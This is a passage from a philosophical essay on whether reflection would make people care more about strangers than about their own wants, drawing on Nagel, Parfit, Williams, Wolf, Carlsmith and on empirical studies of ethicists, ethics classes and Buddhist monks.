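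A person could stop short of full impartiality without contradicting herself. A mother can hold that every mother should put her own children first, a rule as general as the one that everyone's interests count equally. So Singer's argument requires more than consistency from the mother. She must also accept that her tie to her children doesn't justify giving them extra weight, and change what she wants as a result.

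Thomas Nagel tried to supply the missing step in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A woman has a reason to see the dentist today to prevent a toothache next year, because that pain will be as real as any she feels now. In the same way, Nagel argued, other people are as real as she is. If she thinks her pain gives anyone who could stop it a reason to do so, she has to admit that a stranger's pain gives her a reason to stop it if she can. The argument requires her to think of her reasons as reasons for anybody, and she might not. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel allowed that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. If a man badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to go, but the rest of us have little reason to help him.

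In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Nagel also held that altruistic reasons are parasitic on self-interested ones, because altruism involves considering what other people already have reason to want for themselves. If so, Nagel's argument can increase a woman's concern for strangers without making it unlimited. Once everyone alive has all they could use, the argument gives her no reason to settle another galaxy, unless she also has reason to create new people.

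Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* works by weakening self-concern. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, since they are two people. But if only one half had survived, she would have survived in that body, and it is hard to see how the other half's survival could amount to her death. Parfit concluded that what matters is continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than being the same person, and that this continuity comes in degrees. He wrote that after accepting this view he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's.

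Suppose that a woman who values a unit of impartial good at one millionth becomes convinced by Parfit, and her concern for her own future falls to a tenth of what it was. If her concern for strangers doesn't change, the effect is the same as multiplying *k* by ten, so she stops spending on herself at 315 units instead of 999. This result assumes that her self-concern rested on the belief that Parfit refutes, but she may care about her future much as she cares about her children, without any theory of why. It also assumes that her concern for other people's futures doesn't weaken. If both concerns fell to a tenth, her exchange rate would stay the same.

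Schmidtz's claim that caring about others gives people more to live for could persuade even a purely self-regarding person. If she is safe and has time to think, she may ask what she is surviving for, and having no answer tends to weaken her will to survive. The argument doesn't apply to someone struggling to stay alive, because more concerns would only bring her more frustration, so it should apply to more people as the world becomes richer.

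Schmidtz doesn't think reflection supports concern for everybody. He says we can easily respect everyone, in the sense of accepting limits on how we treat them, but we have only a small capacity for real concern. If we tried to care about everyone, our lives would be worse. In the notes to the original 1993 version, he adds that the intensity of our concerns matters more than their number, and that a person who races between half-hearted projects has less to live for. He also accepts that some people could find enough to live for in ambitious projects of their own.

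Schmidtz's argument mostly favours partial concern for family and friends, along with some concern for the strangers a person meets. To support concern for what happens across the galaxies, it would need the further claim that someone can find meaning in how the whole future goes without caring separately about each person in it. Some people seem to find this kind of meaning in a religion or a political cause, but Schmidtz gives no reason why everyone should.

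### Why it might not

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, wanted to show in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that reason favours the general happiness over one's own. He thought he could refute an egoist who says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because other people's happiness must be good from that point of view too. But an egoist could instead claim only that his happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, and Sidgwick found no mistake in that. He concluded that it is reasonable to pursue either one's own happiness or everyone's, and that only a morally ordered universe, such as one in which God rewards virtue, could guarantee that the two never conflict.

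Sidgwick's egoist assumes that the difference between one person and another is deep enough to justify a special concern for oneself, which Parfit denies. Even if Sidgwick is right, reflection doesn't favour egoism but leaves open the exchange rate between personal wants and impartial concern, which a woman could reasonably set high or low. Great wealth would also remove much of the conflict between the two for a person with satiable wants, though not in choices such as the one between the cautious and ambitious options.

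Bernard Williams thought that defenders of impartial morality misunderstood what keeps people going. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he described ground projects, the commitments that give someone a reason to go on living. He argued that it would be unreasonable to expect a man to give up such a project for an impartially better world, because without it he would have no interest in being in that world. His argument assumes that reflection always starts from a particular person's commitments and can't simply replace them. As Tubert explains, Williams held a similar view of reasons in general, on which a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the desires, loyalties and projects she already has.

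In her own version of this view, Tubert distinguishes desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. If a woman wants to catch a bus only because she wants to be at the beach, she should stop wanting to catch it once she learns that it goes somewhere else. But if she simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, there is no further desire to check it against, and a rational adviser should treat it as part of her situation. Reflection of this sort would keep a woman's concern for strangers if that concern is basic in the same way, but it wouldn't create any if she has none and nothing else she wants leads to it.

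Williams's argument limits the impartial share less than it may seem to, because ground projects can require few resources. A pianist needs a piano and an audience, and she can have both while wanting happy lives in every galaxy. Some ground projects are themselves impartial. A doctor might not want to go on living if she could not help end malaria, whoever suffers from it.

In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf argued that we should not aspire to a life devoted entirely to morality. A person who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Wolf thought we rightly admire such pursuits and can judge a life by standards of personal excellence as well as moral ones. Her claim is about what is worth wanting, so it goes further than Scheffler's claim that morality permits us to favour ourselves. Her argument requires those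 other standards to keep their authority after reflection.

Wolf's saint has no time for the oboe because so many people are hungry and the day is short. A woman who owned galaxies could practise all morning while machines built hospitals around other stars. Wolf's argument therefore gives her a good reason not to become a saint, but hardly any reason to care less about how those galaxies are used. The remaining conflict is one of character. Wolf thought, for example, that a saint would have to give up cynical or sarcastic humour, and wealth would not make such humour easier to combine with kindness.

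In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether there is any one self that a person would become on reflection. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal reflection includes reading the novel, her impartial share might fall to nothing, and she would then regard her new view as an insight. We need a reason to exclude the novel, and "it makes people selfish" is a reason only if we have already decided that selfishness is an error. An egoist could object in the same way to a book that turned its readers into altruists.

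The order in which a person learns things might also matter. Someone who reads the egoist's novel at twenty and works in a refugee camp at thirty could end up with different wants from someone who does them in the reverse order. Railton's account would be more definite if the order made no lasting difference, but he concedes that this is a big "if".

Carlsmith concludes that a person has many possible reflective selves and has to decide how far to trust each one. He thinks they might still agree on some things, since none of his own plausible reflective selves would want to spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of a woman's reflective selves cared about strangers, we could say that reflection supports her impartial concern, even if they disagreed about how strong it should be.

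### People who have thought about ethics

If reflection strengthens impartial concern, we might expect people who reflect on ethics for a living to have more of it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. On average, the ethicists thought a professor should give 7% of their income to charity, while the other two groups said 5%. But the ethicists reported giving about 4%, the same as the professors outside philosophy. The other philosophers reported 3%.

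The results for meat were similar. Sixty percent of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the rest considered regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, a share not clearly different from those in the other groups. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no issue on which the ethicists behaved unequivocally better than both comparison groups.

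These figures could mean that years of study change what people believe without changing what they want, or that the ethicists want to do better and fail. The survey also can't show the effect of studying ethics, since ethicists chose their field. Perhaps the people who struggle most with moral questions become ethicists, and would have behaved worse without the training.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear the arguments. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity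 group. The researchers also collected 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 students. Among larger purchases, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a second study, without random assignment to a control group, the same researchers found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%.

This is some of the best evidence that moral arguments can change what people do, and it concerns animals, who are well outside most people's circle of concern. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching caused the change, and other attempts have been less successful. Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 41 randomised studies in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), and found that consumption fell by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations. Many of those studies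 tested appeals to health or the environment, with no moral argument.

Experiments on giving have also had mixed results. Christopher McVey and Schwitzgebel found that a story about a child helped by donations made people give more, but that philosophical arguments alone had no detectable effect. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would increase donations. Participants could donate part of a possible $10 bonus. People who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for people who read no argument. Singer and Lindauer argued that a small sum can protect a child in a poor country from blindness, and that readers would gladly pay it to protect their own child. In a 2020 experiment, Lindauer and colleagues found that a version of Singer's argument for helping distant strangers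 raised donations about as much as a photograph of a child in need.

### Fast and slow decisions

Psychologists have also tested whether people become more or less generous when they stop to think. In a typical experiment, some participants have to decide within ten seconds how much money to share, while others have to wait at least ten seconds. Other experiments occupy some participants with a memory task. David Rand combined 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants, in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016). When cooperating could not benefit them, participants pushed towards intuition cooperated 17.3% more than those pushed towards deliberation. This would suggest that thinking makes people more selfish.

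Later analyses don't support that conclusion. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) examined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much weaker effect, which disappeared when they left out six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens (2020) looked at altruism specifically. Across 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants, they found that promoting intuition had an effect very close to zero.

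### Monks who deny the self

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested something closer to Parfit's argument. Many Buddhists believe that no lasting self exists, so the researchers compared Tibetan monks with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. They expected people who denied the self to fear death less and to be more generous. The monks denied the continuity of the self more strongly than any other group, but they also feared death the most and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

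The result is some evidence against the idea that people care more about others when they stop believing in a deep self. The comparison doesn't show that the doctrine made the monks less generous, since monks differ from other people in many ways. The monks may also have studied the doctrine without absorbing it, and decades of meditation might have a different effect. If so, a person can sincerely accept Parfit's conclusion and still care about herself as much as before.

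### Why these studies say little about full reflection

None of the participants in these experiments came close to reflecting fully. Ten seconds is too short for careful reflection before sharing some money, and even a 50-minute class leaves a student with nearly all the ignorance she started with. The classes and the contest also tested arguments for giving more or eating less meat, usually without a strong case on the other side. A person who reflected fully would read Sidgwick, Williams and Wolf as well as Singer, and would hear the best replies to all of them. After a year of this, she might reject arguments that had persuaded her in an afternoon and accept some that had not.

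The studies also measure what people do with a lunch or a few dollars. Choices that small can't show whether a person's impartial concern levels off, since even gifts worth millions can't. Most of the experiments involve people or animals that already exist, while the largest possible claims on impartial concern come from lives that nobody has yet created.

The ethics professors come closest to having reflected at length, but they differ from A+ in almost every other way, with ordinary human imaginations, limited willpower and financial obligations. I think the studies justify concluding only that arguments can shift people's moral opinions and sometimes their behaviour, and that neither hurried nor unhurried people are reliably more generous.

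### Declining to follow one's reflective self

People might also learn what they would want on reflection and ignore it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay that also gives the argument from abundance, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She may still buy it even though she suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she could no longer justify giving her partner's interests more weight than anyone else's and would want to spend the money differently.

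MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make such cases common. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But the two suspect that most people today would find the idea senseless, assume that reflection wouldn't change their minds, or see their reflective selves as unpleasantly alien. Some would accept only a limited kind of reflection that could never question a favourite belief, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Explaining the reasons might not help, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

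They also distinguish wanting to do certain good things from wanting to do whatever is best. A woman who wants to help the poor, and believes that this is best, might keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better, whereas a woman who wants to do what is best would switch. Only the second woman has a strong motive to consult her reflective self. Even she might hesitate if she thought that accepting a moral conclusion would force her to act on it, since people are often reluctant to hear how much they ought to give to charity.

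*Good advice and rational action* (2000) argues that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and can take advice only from other people. A machine that claimed to speak for a woman's reflective self would be one more adviser, and she could reasonably ask why she should believe it.

All this matters a great deal for predicting what people will do, but much less for what their idealised preferences contain. If a woman would care about strangers a thousand times more after reflection, her idealised preferences include that greater concern whether or not she ever acts on it, just as clear fluids would be better for Lonnie even if he insisted on milk. Most people could therefore be quite content with a future that is nearly worthless by the standard of their idealised preferences.

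The two questions are harder to separate if a way of reflecting is correct only because the person accepts it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that she would have to choose, for example, how much weight to give her first intuitions against simpler theories, and how far she is willing to move from her present wants. A woman who says that no argument could make her treat her daughter as a stranger may be refusing to follow her reflective self, or she may be setting the limits within which reflection counts as hers. In the second case, her idealised preferences keep their partial concern, and it would be wrong to say she falls short of them.

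### Changes in weight and changes in shape

Most of the arguments so far are about how much weight reflection would give to impartial good. Reflection could also change how the value of each kind of good grows with resources, which matters far more when there are enough resources. The table shows how several changes would affect the woman whose impartial concern levelled off at 0.1, with a trillion units at stake and her first unit of impartial good worth one millionth.

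| Change after reflection | Value from self-regarding wants | Value from impartial good | Impartial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Impartial concern doubles in weight | about 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Impartial concern becomes linear | about 1 | 1 million | 99.9999% |
| Impartial concern becomes linear but a thousand times weaker | about 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Impartial concern becomes linear, and she also comes to value copies of herself at two millionths per unit | about 2 million | 0 | 0% |

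Doubling her concern for strangers hardly increases the impartial share. If her concern instead became linear in the number of people helped, it would get almost all the value, even if she also cared a thousand times less about each stranger. She might make it linear if she noticed that it levelled off only because she couldn't picture more than a few hundred people at once. Reflection could also reduce the impartial share, if the paradoxes of tiny chances and enormous values led her to accept a low ceiling on her concern.

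The last row shows that reflection could also make her self-regarding wants much harder to satisfy. Here Parfit's argument could have the opposite effect from the one he described. If continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, an exact copy of her gives her most of what she wants from surviving. After reading Parfit, she might therefore want a galaxy full of copies that she might once have dismissed as strangers who looked like her.
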